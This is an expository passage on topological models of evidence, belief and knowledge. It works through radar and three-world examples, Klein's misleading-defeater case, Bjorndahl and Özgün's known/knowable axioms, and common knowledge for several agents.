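Suppose a car is traveling at 51, and a policeman has three readings: (40, 45) from a faulty radar, and (46, 56) and (50, 60) from two working ones. He doesn't know which radar is faulty. To combine such evidence, van Benthem and Pacuit use *bodies of evidence*, which are collections of evidence in which any finite number of pieces share a world. A body is maximal if no other piece can be added to it. The agent believes P if every maximal body supports P, meaning that P is true at all the worlds that its pieces share.

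The policeman has two maximal bodies of evidence. One contains the faulty reading, the other contains the two correct readings, which overlap in the interval (50, 56), and both contain X, as every maximal body does. He therefore believes that the speed is between 40 and 45 or between 50 and 56. If he had only the faulty reading, he would falsely believe that the speed is between 40 and 45. But 51 would still be in X, so he could correct this belief later.

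This definition works whenever the agent has finitely many pieces of evidence, but it can fail when she has infinitely many. Let the worlds be the natural numbers, and suppose that for every n she has the piece {n, n+1, n+2, …}, meaning "the number is at least n". Any finite collection of these pieces has a number in common, so the whole family is a body of evidence, and it is the only maximal one. But no number belongs to every piece, so their intersection is empty. The empty set is a subset of every proposition, so she believes everything, including contradictions.

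No two pieces of evidence conflict here. The problem arises because she checks only finitely many pieces at a time for consistency but bases her beliefs on all of them at once. Using only finite bodies of evidence would not help, because none of them is maximal.

Baltag and colleagues instead require the evidence for P to be strong enough, but not as strong as possible. On their definition, the agent believes P if every finite body of evidence can be extended to a finite body that supports P. In the example, she believes P exactly when P contains every number from some point on. She believes that the number is at least 1,000, and the same for every other bound, but she does not believe a contradiction. Her beliefs cannot all be true together, although any finite number of them can, as in the infinite lottery.

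The two definitions agree when the evidence is finite, but they can disagree on infinite evidence even when both give consistent beliefs. If we add to the example a world ω, where there is no such number, and include ω in every piece of evidence, the pieces share only ω. Van Benthem and Pacuit's agent therefore believes ω is the actual world. On the newer definition she does not, because no finite part of her evidence rules out all the numbers. This seems a reasonable restriction for an agent who can combine only finitely many pieces.

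### The topology of evidence

The newer definition has a simple form in the topology whose basis consists of all nonempty intersections of finitely many pieces of evidence. The open sets are the unions of these intersections, together with the empty set. Baltag and colleagues give these sets epistemic names.

| Name | Definition | Example from the three readings |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | A single piece | (46, 56) |
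| Combined evidence | A nonempty intersection of finitely many pieces | (50, 56) |
| Argument for P | A nonempty open set inside P | (50, 56), for "over 50" |
| Justification for P | A dense open set inside P | (40, 45) ∪ (50, 56), for "under 60" |

A justification is an argument compatible with all the agent's evidence. The set (50, 56) is not a justification for "over 50", because the faulty reading (40, 45) contradicts it.

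The agent believes P exactly when she has a justification for P, which means that the interior of P is dense. To see this, suppose that every piece of combined evidence e can be strengthened to combined evidence inside P. The stronger evidence is an open subset of both e and P, so the interior of P meets every e and is dense. Conversely, if the interior of P is dense, its intersection with any e is a nonempty open set and therefore contains some combined evidence, which lies inside both e and P.

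Equivalently, the agent believes P when the set of worlds where P is false is nowhere dense. Topologists often treat nowhere dense sets as negligible, so she believes what is true at almost all worlds.

She *knows* P at x when she has a justification for P that is true at x, that is, when the interior of P is dense and contains x. When the car is doing 51, the policeman knows that it is doing less than 60, although one of his radars is wrong. He does not know or even believe that it is speeding, although a correct reading entails that it is.

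Open sets now stand for evidence the agent has, whereas in the earlier radar example they stood for readings she could get. The difference matters because, if every open interval of speeds were a piece of the policeman's evidence, a dense open set would have to meet all of them. He could then believe that the speed is not exactly 50, but never that the car is speeding.

### Two cases with three worlds

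Suppose the worlds are 1, 2 and 3, and 1 is the actual world. The table compares two agents who both have the trivial piece of evidence {1, 2, 3}. The first also has {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and the second also has {1, 2} and {3}.

| | Evidence {1, 2} and {2, 3} | Evidence {1, 2} and {3} |
|---|---|---|
| Nonempty open sets | {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Dense open sets | All four | Only {1, 2, 3} |
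| Strongest belief | {2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| True evidence for {1, 2}? | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in {1, 2}? | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of {1, 2}? | Yes | No |

If the actual world is 1, an agent with the evidence {1, 2} and {2, 3} combines the two pieces and falsely believes that the actual world is 2. Despite this false belief, she still knows {1, 2}, because it is true at world 1 and compatible with all her evidence.

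If an agent's evidence is {1, 2} and {3}, she believes only what is certain. The evidence {1, 2} is true, so she would know it under the interior semantics. But {3} contradicts it, and she cannot tell which piece is wrong. So she can have direct evidence for something without believing it.

If ten reliable witnesses reported {1, 2} and one reported {3}, she would still have no belief either way, because Baltag and colleagues' model records only which sets are evidence, with no measure or ranking of reliability. This limits the theory, since people usually settle such conflicts by giving some sources more weight than others. In *Logic of Justified Beliefs Based on Argumentation*, Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada (2021) instead select evidence using abstract argumentation theory, which they use to model decisions with contradictory information. They define two more notions, *grounded* and *fully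 grounded* belief, on the same topological models.

### The resulting logics

From here on, ★ stands for the knowledge just defined, B for belief, and int for having true evidence. Kφ still means that φ is true throughout the current information state. That state is now all of X, so Kφ means that the agent is certain of φ.

Belief satisfies KD45 on every topological space. It is consistent because the empty set is not dense. Both introspection axioms hold because the agent has the same beliefs at every world. To show that she believes the conjunction of any two things she believes, let U and V be dense open sets and W any nonempty open set. Since U is dense, W ∩ U is nonempty. It is also open, so it meets V. Therefore W meets U ∩ V, so U ∩ V is dense.

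Stalnaker's principles connecting knowledge and belief also hold on every space, not just on extremally disconnected ones. The main one to check is full belief, Bφ → B★φ. If the agent believes φ, the interior of φ is dense. She knows φ at exactly the worlds in that interior, so the set of worlds where she knows φ is open and dense, and she therefore believes that she knows φ.

The logic of this knowledge is S4.2. Its characteristic axiom follows from a stronger principle:

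L★φ → K¬★¬φ

If the agent knows φ at some world, then she does not know ¬φ at any world. This is because the interior of φ is dense, so it meets every nonempty open set, and no such set can be an argument for ¬φ.

Baltag and colleagues prove that KD45, S4.2 and Stalnaker's combined system are complete for these definitions on the class of all topological spaces. For S4.2, they start from a preorder in which some worlds are accessible from every world, and take the upward-closed sets as the open sets. Every nonempty open set contains those worlds and is therefore dense. Knowledge then reduces to truth at all accessible worlds, and the rest of the proof proceeds as for S4.

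Any sentence about belief that KD45 does not prove is false in some finite model where the agent has one nontrivial piece of evidence, C, and exactly one world lies outside C. In such a model, the agent believes whatever is true throughout C. The logic of belief alone is therefore the same whether the agent's evidence is a single set or a large collection of conflicting reports.

Expressing the difference requires a richer language. Let Eφ mean that some true piece of direct evidence supports φ. Then E, int and K together can define all the other notions. For example:

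- Bφ ↔ K¬int¬int φ
- ★φ ↔ int φ ∧ Bφ

E does not satisfy the conjunction law. At world 2, an agent with the evidence {1, 2} and {2, 3} has true direct evidence for each of these propositions, but only combined evidence for {2}. The complete system has the S5 axioms for K, the S4 axioms for int, a rule that lets us infer Eφ → Eψ from φ → ψ, and four further axioms:

- Kφ → Eφ, because X is a piece of evidence.
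- Eφ → int φ, because direct evidence is also combined evidence.
- Eφ → EEφ, because a piece that supports φ also supports "I have true direct evidence for φ".
- (Eφ ∧ Kψ) → E(φ ∧ Kψ), because every piece supports what is certain.

This logic has the finite model property and is decidable. The logic of van Benthem and Pacuit's belief lacks the finite model property.

The hard part of the completeness proof is making the pieces of evidence generate the right topology. The standard methods produce a finite model with a preorder for int and a family of pieces for E, but some of the smallest neighbourhoods in the preorder may not be intersections of pieces. Baltag and colleagues solve this by making two copies of every world. For each piece e and each world y in e, they add a piece that contains the worlds accessible from y in the first copy and all of e in the second. The intersection of this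 new piece with the first copy of e is the smallest neighbourhood of y in that copy. The new pieces do not change the truth value of any sentence Eφ, because each contains copies of exactly the worlds in e.

### How true evidence can destroy knowledge

In the Moss–Parikh logic, an agent who knows an atomic fact never loses that knowledge by learning more, but the knowledge defined here can be lost that way. The philosopher Peter Klein describes a taxpayer, Loretta, who has carefully worked out that she owes $500. She asks her accountant to check her return. He finds no errors and means to write back "Your return contains no errors", but leaves out the word "no". If Loretta reads the letter, she will stop believing that she owes $500, even though she does owe it.

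The model with the evidence {1, 2} and {2, 3} fits this story.

| World | Does she owe $500? | What does the letter say? | Is the letter right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Yes | There are errors | No |
| 2 | Yes | There are no errors | Yes |
| 3 | No | There are errors | Yes |

Loretta's calculation is the piece of evidence {1, 2}, and her assumption that the accountant's letters are accurate is {2, 3}. Before she reads the letter, she knows {1, 2}. The letter adds the piece {1, 3}, which is true. Intersecting the three pieces in pairs gives {1}, {2} and {3} as combined evidence. Since {3} contradicts {1, 2}, she no longer believes that she owes $500.

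Her *conditional beliefs* already point to this result. She believes P conditionally on Q if every piece of combined evidence compatible with Q can be strengthened to combined evidence that is still compatible with Q and supports Q → P. Let Q be {1, 3} and P be {1, 2}. The piece {2, 3} is compatible with Q but does not support Q → P, and the only stronger evidence, {2}, is incompatible with Q. So even before the letter arrives, she does not believe, conditionally on its reporting errors, that she owes $500.

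The example challenges one family of responses to the Gettier problem. According to the *stability* theory, an agent knows P if P is true and no true information would make her give up her belief in it. Keith Lehrer and others also require that no true information would defeat her justification. On both views, Loretta never knew that she owed $500, because true information about what the letter says would defeat her belief. This seems wrong, because she did the calculation properly and the letter contains a slip.

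Klein's solution is to disregard *misleading* defeaters, which work by supporting something false. Baltag and colleagues formalize this by calling a proposition Q misleading at x if combining it with the agent's evidence yields new combined evidence that is false at x. The letter is misleading at world 1 because {1, 3} and {2, 3} combine into {3}, which is false there. Without her assumption about the accountant, Loretta would still know what she owes despite the letter, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} would combine into {1}.

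In Russell's stopped clock example, by contrast, someone has two pieces of evidence, that the clock shows noon and that it works. Together these entail that it is noon, so she believes that it is noon, which is true. But only the first piece of evidence is true, and it does not entail that it is noon, so she does not know the time. If she learns that the clock has stopped, she loses her belief. This information is not misleading, because it yields no false combined evidence.

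Baltag and colleagues prove that an agent knows P at x exactly when she has an argument for P that she would continue to believe after adding any proposition that is not misleading. If she knows P, she has a dense open set U inside P that contains x. After she adds a proposition that is not misleading, U still meets all her old evidence because it is dense, and it meets all the new combined evidence because that evidence also contains x. So she continues to believe U. Conversely, suppose she has an argument U for P that she would continue to believe after any such addition. The proposition {x} is not misleading at x, so U must be compatible with it and therefore contains x. U is also compatible with all her existing evidence, so she knows P.

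A belief can survive the addition of any proposition that is not misleading and still not be knowledge. Suppose the evidence is {2} and {2, 3}, and let P be {1, 2}. At world 1, the agent correctly believes P but does not know it, because her only argument for it is {2}, which is false. The propositions that are not misleading at world 1 are {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and X, and she would still believe P after adding any of them. But if she adds {1}, her old argument {2} is no longer a justification, and her belief now rests on {1, 2}. Her belief is stable only because a new justification replaces the old one, and most defenders of the stricter theory would deny that this is knowledge.

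The theorem implies that any evidence that destroys knowledge counts as misleading. How plausible this is depends on which assumptions we include in the agent's evidence.

Michael Clark's "no false lemma" theory of knowledge requires only that the agent's reasons contain nothing false. Baltag and colleagues describe their theory as stronger, because it also requires her argument to be compatible with the rest of her evidence. For example, at world 1 with the evidence {1, 2} and {3}, she has a true argument for {1, 2} but does not know it.

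However, she does not believe {1, 2} in that case either, and Clark's theory is about when a belief counts as knowledge. If we require belief, the difference disappears from these models. Suppose the agent believes P and has a true argument for it. The union of this argument and any justification for P is a dense open subset of P containing the actual world, so she knows P. The models do not record which of her arguments she relies on, and a fuller comparison with Clark's theory would need this information.

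### Belief with limited resources

Evidence models describe the evidence an agent already has. Baltag and colleagues suggest adding a larger family of potential evidence, along with the effort modality. The sentence ◇★φ would then mean that the agent could learn φ inductively, from further evidence that need not make φ certain.

Majer and colleagues specify, for each world and each open set, which resources are enough for an agent to obtain that set as evidence. The agent believes P with budgets a and b if a is enough to obtain some evidence U that supports P, and U is compatible with all the consistent evidence that can be obtained with b. She knows P if U is also true. Increasing a can only add beliefs, because more evidence is available to support them, whereas increasing b can only remove beliefs, because U must be compatible with more evidence. If both budgets are unlimited and every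 open set can be obtained with some resources, the definitions become those of Baltag and colleagues.

For example, suppose an observer watches the binary stream 1111…, and reading each digit costs one unit. She can obtain any correct initial segment and one garbled reading, 110. Let P be "the first three digits are all 1". With a budget of three for support, she can obtain the evidence 111. If the budget for objections is two, the strongest objection available is 11, which is compatible with 111, so she both believes and knows P. If the budget for objections is three, she can also obtain 110, which contradicts 111, so she no longer believes P.

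When both budgets are small, the definition describes a belief whose supporting evidence is easy to obtain and which has been tested only against objections that are easy to raise. Majer and colleagues compare this to the spread of unsubstantiated claims on social networks.

Limited budgets also affect how evidence combines. In one of Majer and colleagues' examples, an agent at world x needs 42 units to verify {x, y}, 42 to verify {x, z}, and 43 to verify {x}. With a budget of 42, she can verify either of the first two propositions but not their conjunction, {x}.

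Their general conditions do not fit conflicting evidence well. One condition is that the resources for U and the resources for V are together enough for the intersection of U and V. In the stream example, combining two numbers of digits gives the larger number, so three digits would have to be enough for the intersection of 111 and 110, which is empty. Another condition is that whatever is enough for a set is enough for every set that contains it, so three digits would be enough to obtain evidence for every proposition.

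Majer and colleagues allow noisy readings in their stream example, but the costs in that example violate the condition on intersections whenever two readings conflict. The definition of belief with two budgets still makes sense without this condition, but the completeness theorems assume it and so do not cover the noisy stream. Evidence models avoid this problem because contradictory pieces of evidence never form combined evidence.

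### Evidence without classical logic

All the systems so far use classical logic, in which a contradiction entails everything. In *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, Sedlár (2026) asks whether the dense-open definition of belief also works with a weaker logic. The formula for belief, K¬int¬int φ, uses two negations, together with int, to express that no evidence excludes int φ. A non-classical negation might not express this.

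In intuitionistic logic, K¬int¬int φ still means that φ contains a dense open set. Each world is a partial situation, and a preorder relates each situation to those that contain at least as much information. The sentence ¬φ is true at x when φ is false at x and at every situation that extends x. Sedlár requires every open set to be upward-closed in this preorder, so if an open set contains no situation where φ is true, ¬φ is true throughout it. The evidence that excludes φ is therefore exactly the evidence that supports ¬φ, as in classical logic.

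Relevant logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, is less straightforward. Each world x has a partner x*, and ¬φ is true at x when φ is not true at x*, so both φ and ¬φ can be true at the same world. Sedlár uses two models with the worlds 1, 2, 3 and 4 to show that the language cannot express belief in this setting. The partner of 1 is 3, the partner of 2 is 4, and an atom A is true only at 1 and 2, so ¬A is true at 1 and 2 as well.

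In one model, the only nonempty open sets are {1, 2} and the whole space, so {1, 2} is dense and the agent believes A. The other model also has the open sets {3} and {1, 2, 3}. The evidence {3} is disjoint from {1, 2}, so the agent does not believe A. But at each world, every sentence has the same truth value in both models. Negation, int and K can define only the empty set, {1, 2} and the whole space, so no sentence is true exactly where A is not.

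Sedlár therefore adds an operator that means "some true evidence excludes φ", interpreted as the interior of the set of worlds where φ is not true. With it, the language can express both belief and knowledge. He proves completeness for the intuitionistic system and for the extended relevant one, which also solves an open problem about how to axiomatise the basic relevant logic with K. In the relevant system, an agent can have inconsistent beliefs without believing everything, but she is still logically omniscient relative to the weaker logic. If φ relevantly entails ψ, any dense open set inside φ also lies inside ψ, so she believes ψ whenever she believes φ.

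## Known, knowable and believed at an information state

Bjorndahl and Özgün add belief to the Moss–Parikh semantics instead of working with evidence models. In their logic, Kφ means that the agent's current evidence entails φ, int φ means that some available observation could establish φ, and Bφ means that the agent believes φ. They arrive at their axioms by examining Stalnaker's principles, which link belief to a single knowledge operator, ★.

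### Two meanings of "available evidence"

If an agent knows whatever the available evidence entails, "available" can mean either that she has the evidence or only that she could get it. Bjorndahl and Özgün argue that Stalnaker's principles require both meanings.

*Knowledge implies belief*, ★φ → Bφ, is plausible for evidence an agent already has, but not for evidence the agent could still get. If the policeman's reading entails that a car is speeding, he should believe that it is. But when the car is doing 51 and his reading is (46, 56), a better radar would show that it is speeding, and he has no reason to believe this until he uses that radar.

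*Full belief*, Bφ → B★φ, is plausible only for evidence the agent could get. Stalnaker uses "belief" to mean certainty. Someone who is certain that nothing can travel faster than light need not be certain that she already has evidence that guarantees it, but she should be certain that such evidence exists. Otherwise, her certainty would be irresponsible.

If ★ means K in both principles, the difference between belief and knowledge disappears:

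1. Bφ → BKφ, by full belief.
2. BKφ → ¬B¬Kφ, by consistency.
3. ¬B¬Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ, because knowledge implies belief.
4. ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, by axiom 5 for K.

Every belief would then be knowledge, so nobody could believe anything false. If ★ means int throughout, belief is again the closure of the interior, which works only on extremally disconnected spaces.

Bjorndahl and Özgün conclude that the principles seem right together only because the meaning of "knowledge" changes between them. Majer and colleagues make the same point about their example of robots exploring a network. They define when a property is "known" but add that "knowable" would be a better word, because the definition requires only that suitable explorations be possible.

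The charge of equivocation depends on the assumption that knowledge rests on evidence that cannot be false. Baltag and colleagues define a fallible kind of knowledge that requires a true justification. It satisfies all of Stalnaker's principles on every space without any change of meaning, so someone who accepts it can keep the original principles.

### The reworked axioms

The new logic starts from Bjorndahl's axioms for K and int: S5 for K, S4 for int, and Kφ → int φ. The table shows the new form of each of Stalnaker's principles.

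| Principle | Original | New form | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Unchanged | Belief alone |
| Positive introspection | Bφ → ★Bφ | Bφ → KBφ | The known |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → ★¬Bφ | ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ | The known |
| Knowledge implies belief | ★φ → Bφ | Kφ → Bφ | The known |
| Full belief | Bφ → B★φ | Bφ → B int φ | The knowable |

Both introspection principles are stated in terms of what is known rather than what is knowable, because an agent needs no further observation to find out what she believes. Bjorndahl and Özgün call the new form of the full belief principle *responsible belief*. Under this principle, an agent who believes φ also believes that some evidence could establish φ.

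Consistency and negative introspection need not be axioms, because they follow from the others. To derive negative introspection, suppose the agent does not believe φ. Then she does not know that she believes φ, and by axiom 5 she knows that she lacks this knowledge. But if she did believe φ, she would know that she believed it, so she knows that she does not believe φ.

Three more axioms complete the system:

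- *Distribution:* B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ).
- *Weak factivity:* Bφ → ¬int¬φ. Her belief may be false, but no available observation could show that it is.
- *Confident belief:* B(int φ ∨ int¬int φ). She believes that φ is either knowable or knowably unknowable.

Consistency follows from distribution and weak factivity, since every observation refutes a contradiction.

Bjorndahl and Özgün point out that replacing int with K turns all these axioms into theorems of Stalnaker's system. They therefore claim to assume nothing new except the distinction between the known and the knowable. This claim understates the strength of weak factivity. With K in place of int, the axiom requires a belief to be compatible only with the evidence the agent has. The int version also requires the belief to be compatible with evidence she has not yet seen and, by positive introspection, requires her to know that no available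 observation could refute it.

### Reducing belief to the other two operators

These axioms prove the equivalence that also defines belief in evidence models:

Bφ ↔ K¬int¬int φ

An agent believes φ exactly when she knows that no available observation could rule out that φ is knowable. In Stalnaker's system, she believes φ when her knowledge does not rule out that she knows φ.

The proof from left to right uses responsible belief and weak factivity:

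1. Bφ → B int φ, by responsible belief.
2. B int φ → ¬int¬int φ, by weak factivity.
3. KBφ → K¬int¬int φ, from lines 1 and 2 by the rules for K.
4. Bφ → K¬int¬int φ, from line 3 by positive introspection.

The converse uses confident belief:

1. B(int φ ∨ int¬int φ), by confident belief.
2. (int φ ∨ int¬int φ) → (¬int¬int φ → φ). If int φ is true, so is φ, and if int¬int φ is true, then ¬int¬int φ is false.
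3. B(¬int¬int φ → φ), from lines 1 and 2, because the agent believes every theorem and belief distributes.
4. K¬int¬int φ → B¬int¬int φ, because knowledge implies belief.
5. K¬int¬int φ → Bφ, from lines 3 and 4 by distribution.

The equivalence yields the truth clause. As before, φᵁ is the set of worlds y in U such that φ is true at (y, U). Bφ is true at (x, U) when

U ⊆ closure of int(φᵁ),

that is, when the interior of φᵁ is dense in U. The condition does not mention x, so the agent has the same beliefs at every world in U.

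Confident belief is valid under this clause because every nonempty open subset of U either meets the interior of φᵁ, and so contains worlds where φ is knowable, or lies outside that interior, in which case φ is knowably unknowable throughout the subset.

Bjorndahl and Özgün prove that the axioms are sound and complete for all topological spaces. Replacing every B with K¬int¬int turns any sentence into an equivalent one whose only modal operators are K and int, so the result follows from Bjorndahl's earlier completeness theorem. They also prove that the logic of B alone is KD45.

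Replacing U with X gives the clause Baltag and colleagues use for justified belief. Bjorndahl and Özgün find the agreement striking because the two theories interpret the open sets differently. In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025), each agent has both "hard" evidence, which always contains the actual world, as U does, and "soft" evidence inside the hard evidence, which can be false or contradictory.

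### A car that may be doing exactly 50

Let the policeman's state be U = (46, 56), and let E be the proposition that the car is doing exactly 50. Within U, ¬E is true on (46, 50) ∪ (50, 56). This set is open, and every interval around 50 meets it, so it is dense in U. The policeman therefore believes that the speed is not exactly 50. He does not know it, because 50 is in U.

If the car is doing 51, he is right, and the reading (50.5, 51.5) would let him know it. If the car is doing 50, he is wrong, and no reading would let him find that out. He also believes that some reading would rule out 50, which is also false if the car is doing 50.

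His belief is an instance of confident belief. Let P be "the car is doing over 50". P is knowable (int P) at every speed above 50 and knowably unknowable (int¬int P) at every speed below 50. At exactly 50 it is neither, so believing int P ∨ int¬int P amounts to believing ¬E, that the speed is not exactly 50.

He has no belief about whether the car is speeding, because U contains whole intervals of speeds on each side of 50. On the line, he believes P only when he knows it. If he believes P in a state, that state contains no speeds below 50. Because the state is open, it cannot contain 50 either, so P is true throughout it. Similarly, he believes that the car is within the limit only when he knows it.

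Further observation never removes a belief about the car's speed, because a dense open subset of U is also dense in every smaller open state. If the car is travelling at 50, the policeman keeps his false belief however much more he observes. The logic so far therefore cannot describe a policeman who presumes that a car is within the limit until a reading shows otherwise.

It also departs from Stalnaker's idea that an agent cannot tell certainty from knowledge. By axiom 5, the policeman knows that he does not know ¬E. He therefore believes "the speed is not exactly 50, and I do not know that it is not". This is a Moore sentence, so he can never know it, although int applied to it is true at every speed in U except 50. In *Uncertainty About Evidence*, Bjorndahl and Özgün suggest ◇K as a dynamic notion of knowability. If ◇K replaces int, responsible belief fails for this sentence, because the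 policeman would have to believe that he could come to know it.

### Exceptions that are topologically negligible

The clause lets an agent ignore any nowhere dense set of exceptions, as in evidence models. One objection is that this makes her believe too much. For example, whatever the car's exact speed is, the policeman falsely believes that the car is not going at that speed.

Nowhere dense sets can also have a high probability, so this kind of error is not always harmless. List the rational speeds between 46 and 56 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …, and around each qₙ take an open interval inside U of length at most 0.1/2ⁿ. The union of these intervals is open, and it is dense because every interval of speeds contains a rational number. The policeman therefore believes that the car's speed is in this union. The intervals have a total length of at most 0.1, which is one hundredth of the length of U. If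 all speeds in U are equally likely, his belief has at most a 1 per cent chance of being true.

Conversely, "the speed is irrational" then has probability 1, but he does not believe it. Its interior is empty, so no measurement could establish it, and responsible belief excludes such propositions.

The policeman believes the car's speed is in the union because, whatever he observes, a further observation might still establish that it is. Belief in this sense is therefore not high probability, and the reason for it seems too weak to justify certainty.

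The clause can also allow too few beliefs. If each world on its own forms an open set, the only dense subset of U is U itself, and the agent believes only what she knows. For example, someone who could look at a coin but has not yet done so cannot believe that it landed heads, even if she knows that it is heavily biased towards heads.

### Conjectures that go beyond the evidence

Stalnaker's principles, in their new form, do not imply weak factivity or confident belief, so Bjorndahl and Özgün also study logics without one or both. They evaluate sentences at (x, U, V), where V is an open subset of U called the *doxastic range*. V represents the agent's conjecture about the world, and she believes φ when φ is true throughout V. The actual world x need not be in V.

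This allows ordinary mistakes. If U is (46, 56), V is (46, 50) and the car is doing 51, the policeman falsely believes that the car is within the limit, and a better reading could show him the mistake. His belief is still responsible because V is open, so at every speed in V some observation would establish that the car is within the limit.

The basic axioms in the table are the axioms for K and int, plus distribution, positive introspection, responsible belief, and the principle that knowledge implies belief. Bjorndahl and Özgün prove each system sound and complete.

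| Added to the basic axioms | Condition on V | The agent believes φ when it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any open subset of U | Throughout V |
| Consistency | V is not empty | Throughout V |
| Weak factivity | V is dense in U | Throughout V |
| Confident belief | Any open subset of U | In V, except on a nowhere dense set |
| Weak factivity and confident belief | V = U | In V, except on a nowhere dense set |

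Confident belief needs a different clause. If it required truth throughout V, V would have to lie inside every dense open subset of U. On the line, every speed is missing from some dense open set, so V would be empty and the agent would believe everything. Requiring truth on V only outside a nowhere dense set avoids this. If V is (49, 51), the policeman believes that the speed is between 49 and 51 and is not exactly 50.

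In all but the last of these systems, belief is no longer definable from K and int. They also have no rule for revising a conjecture. If the policeman conjectures (46, 50) and then gets the reading (50.5, 51.5), nothing remains of his old conjecture in the new state. He needs a new one, which the semantics does not determine.

*Uncertainty About Evidence* extends the idea to agents who are unsure what their evidence entails. In its clock example, someone glances at a minute hand that is c minutes past the hour, where c is between 0 and 30. Her glance rules out every position outside (c/2, (c + 30)/2), but because she doesn't know c, she knows only that the hand is between 0 and 30. Responsible belief now requires that an agent who believes φ also believes that her evidence entails φ.

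Suppose she conjectures that the hand is between 10 and 20. If the hand were at 12, her evidence would leave open everything between 6 and 21 and so would not entail her conjecture. She can widen the conjecture to include every position her evidence might leave open, which gives (5, 25). Repeating this gives (2.5, 27.5) and, in the limit, (0, 30). Bjorndahl and Özgün suggest treating these sets as levels of belief, from the boldest to the most cautious. Only the limit satisfies the new requirement, and at that level she believes no more about the hand's position than she knows.

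## Several agents and common knowledge

The obvious extension of the Moss–Parikh semantics to two agents evaluates sentences at a triple (x, U₁, U₂), where x is a world and U₁ and U₂ are information states containing it. This works for what each agent knows about the world, but not for what they know about each other. Suppose a car is doing 51, one policeman has the reading (46, 56), and his colleague has (50.5, 51.5). To check whether the first policeman knows that his colleague does not know the car is speeding, we have to consider every speed in (46, 56), including 47. But (47, (46, 56), (50.5, 51.5)) is not a scenario, because 47 is not in the colleague's interval, so no sentence has a truth value there.

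If the car were doing 47, the colleague's radar would have shown a different reading. The first policeman does not know what that radar shows. A triple cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives the colleague the same information state whatever the car's speed.

### An information state for every agent at every world

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues replace the fixed states with a *neighbourhood function* θ. For each world x in its domain and each agent i, θ gives an open set θ(x)(i) that contains x and lies inside the domain. Sentences are true or false at pairs (x, θ), and Kᵢφ is true at (x, θ) when φ is true at (y, θ) for every y in θ(x)(i). Moving from x to y can change the other agents' information states, because θ also gives their states at y.

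If y is in an agent's state at x, she must have the same state at y. Each agent's states therefore divide the domain into separate cells, and each Kᵢ satisfies S5. Announcements work as they do for Bjorndahl. The functions can be partial because an announcement restricts the domain and every agent's state.

Their example adds two rival treasure hunters, Indiana Jones and Emile Belloq, to Bjorndahl's story of the tomb and the jewel. It also adds a third question, whether the tomb is in Egypt's Valley of Tombs, so there are eight worlds. As before, nobody can learn anything more about an undiscovered tomb, so the four worlds where it is undiscovered form an open set that contains no smaller nonempty one. Each of the other four worlds is an open set by itself.

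Suppose someone has discovered the tomb, it contains the jewel, and it is in the Valley. Belloq knows the location but not whether there is a jewel, so his state contains two worlds. Indiana knows nothing, so at every world his state contains all eight worlds. Belloq then knows that, for all Indiana knows, Belloq does not know the location. To verify this, we move from Belloq's two worlds to a world in Indiana's state where the tomb is undiscovered. With a triple, the evaluation would stop there because that world is not in Belloq's state. θ instead gives Belloq a new state containing the four undiscovered worlds, where he does not know the location.

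If someone announces that the jewel is in the tomb, Belloq's state shrinks to the actual world. Indiana's shrinks to two worlds, so he knows about the jewel and the discovery but still doesn't know the location.

The axioms are those of the single-agent logic, with a separate Kᵢ for each agent, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove them complete. All agents share one topology, so they could all make the same observations, even if they have made different ones so far.

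This solution does not directly fit the example of the two radars. An agent's cells are open sets, and an open interval is connected, so it cannot be divided into several open cells. If one policeman's cell is (46, 56), his colleague's cell at 51 must include that whole interval, so it cannot be (50.5, 51.5). We can repair the example by letting a world specify the car's speed and both radar readings, and by treating propositions such as "the first radar shows 51" as open. Each policeman's cell then contains all the worlds where his own radar shows the same reading.

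Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also describe two earlier approaches. Wáng and Ågotnes give each agent a partition too, but they don't use topology or include announcements. Bernhard Heinemann's language defines each agent's knowledge operator Kᵢ from additional operators instead of treating it as basic. His Kᵢ satisfies only the S4 axioms, and a formula φ can be valid when Kᵢφ is not.

### Common knowledge as a list and as a fixed point

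P is *common knowledge* if everyone knows P, everyone knows that everyone knows P, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people coordinate. Van Benthem and Sarenac study it in the interior semantics, with a separate topology for each agent. For two agents, let int₁ and int₂ be the interior operators, read as "agent 1 knows" and "agent 2 knows", and let EP ("both know P") be int₁P ∧ int₂P.

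There are two standard definitions. On the *list* definition, P is common knowledge when P, EP, EEP and all the later items are true. The *fixed-point* definition takes the largest set C such that

C = P ∩ int₁(C) ∩ int₂(C)

C is then the weakest proposition that entails P and that both agents know whenever it is true. The fixed point always entails the list. With accessibility relations, the list also entails the fixed point, because an agent who knows every item also knows their conjunction, so the conjunction solves the equation.

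This argument fails for interiors because an infinite intersection of open sets need not be open, so an agent can know each item on the list without knowing that they are all true.

Two generals who communicate by messenger provide a simple example. Ann sends a message, Ben confirms it, Ann confirms his confirmation, and so on until a messenger fails to arrive. In world n, exactly n messages arrive, for n = 0, 1, 2, …, and in world ∞ every message arrives. Each general can eventually tell that no further message is coming, but not whether the last one they sent arrived. So Ann cannot tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3, and Ben cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. At ∞, each general has seen only finitely many messages at any given time, so each observation is compatible with every large enough n.

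Let P be "the first message arrived". Ben knows P from 1 upwards, and Ann knows it from 2 upwards, so EP is true from 2 upwards. EEP is true from 3 upwards, and each further item requires one more message. The whole list is therefore true only at ∞. But {∞} is not open for either general, so neither of them ever knows that the whole list is true, and P is not common knowledge in the fixed-point sense at any world. A relational model could not separate the two definitions here, because both would hold at ∞ if only ∞ were accessible from it, and both would fail there if some finite number were accessible too.

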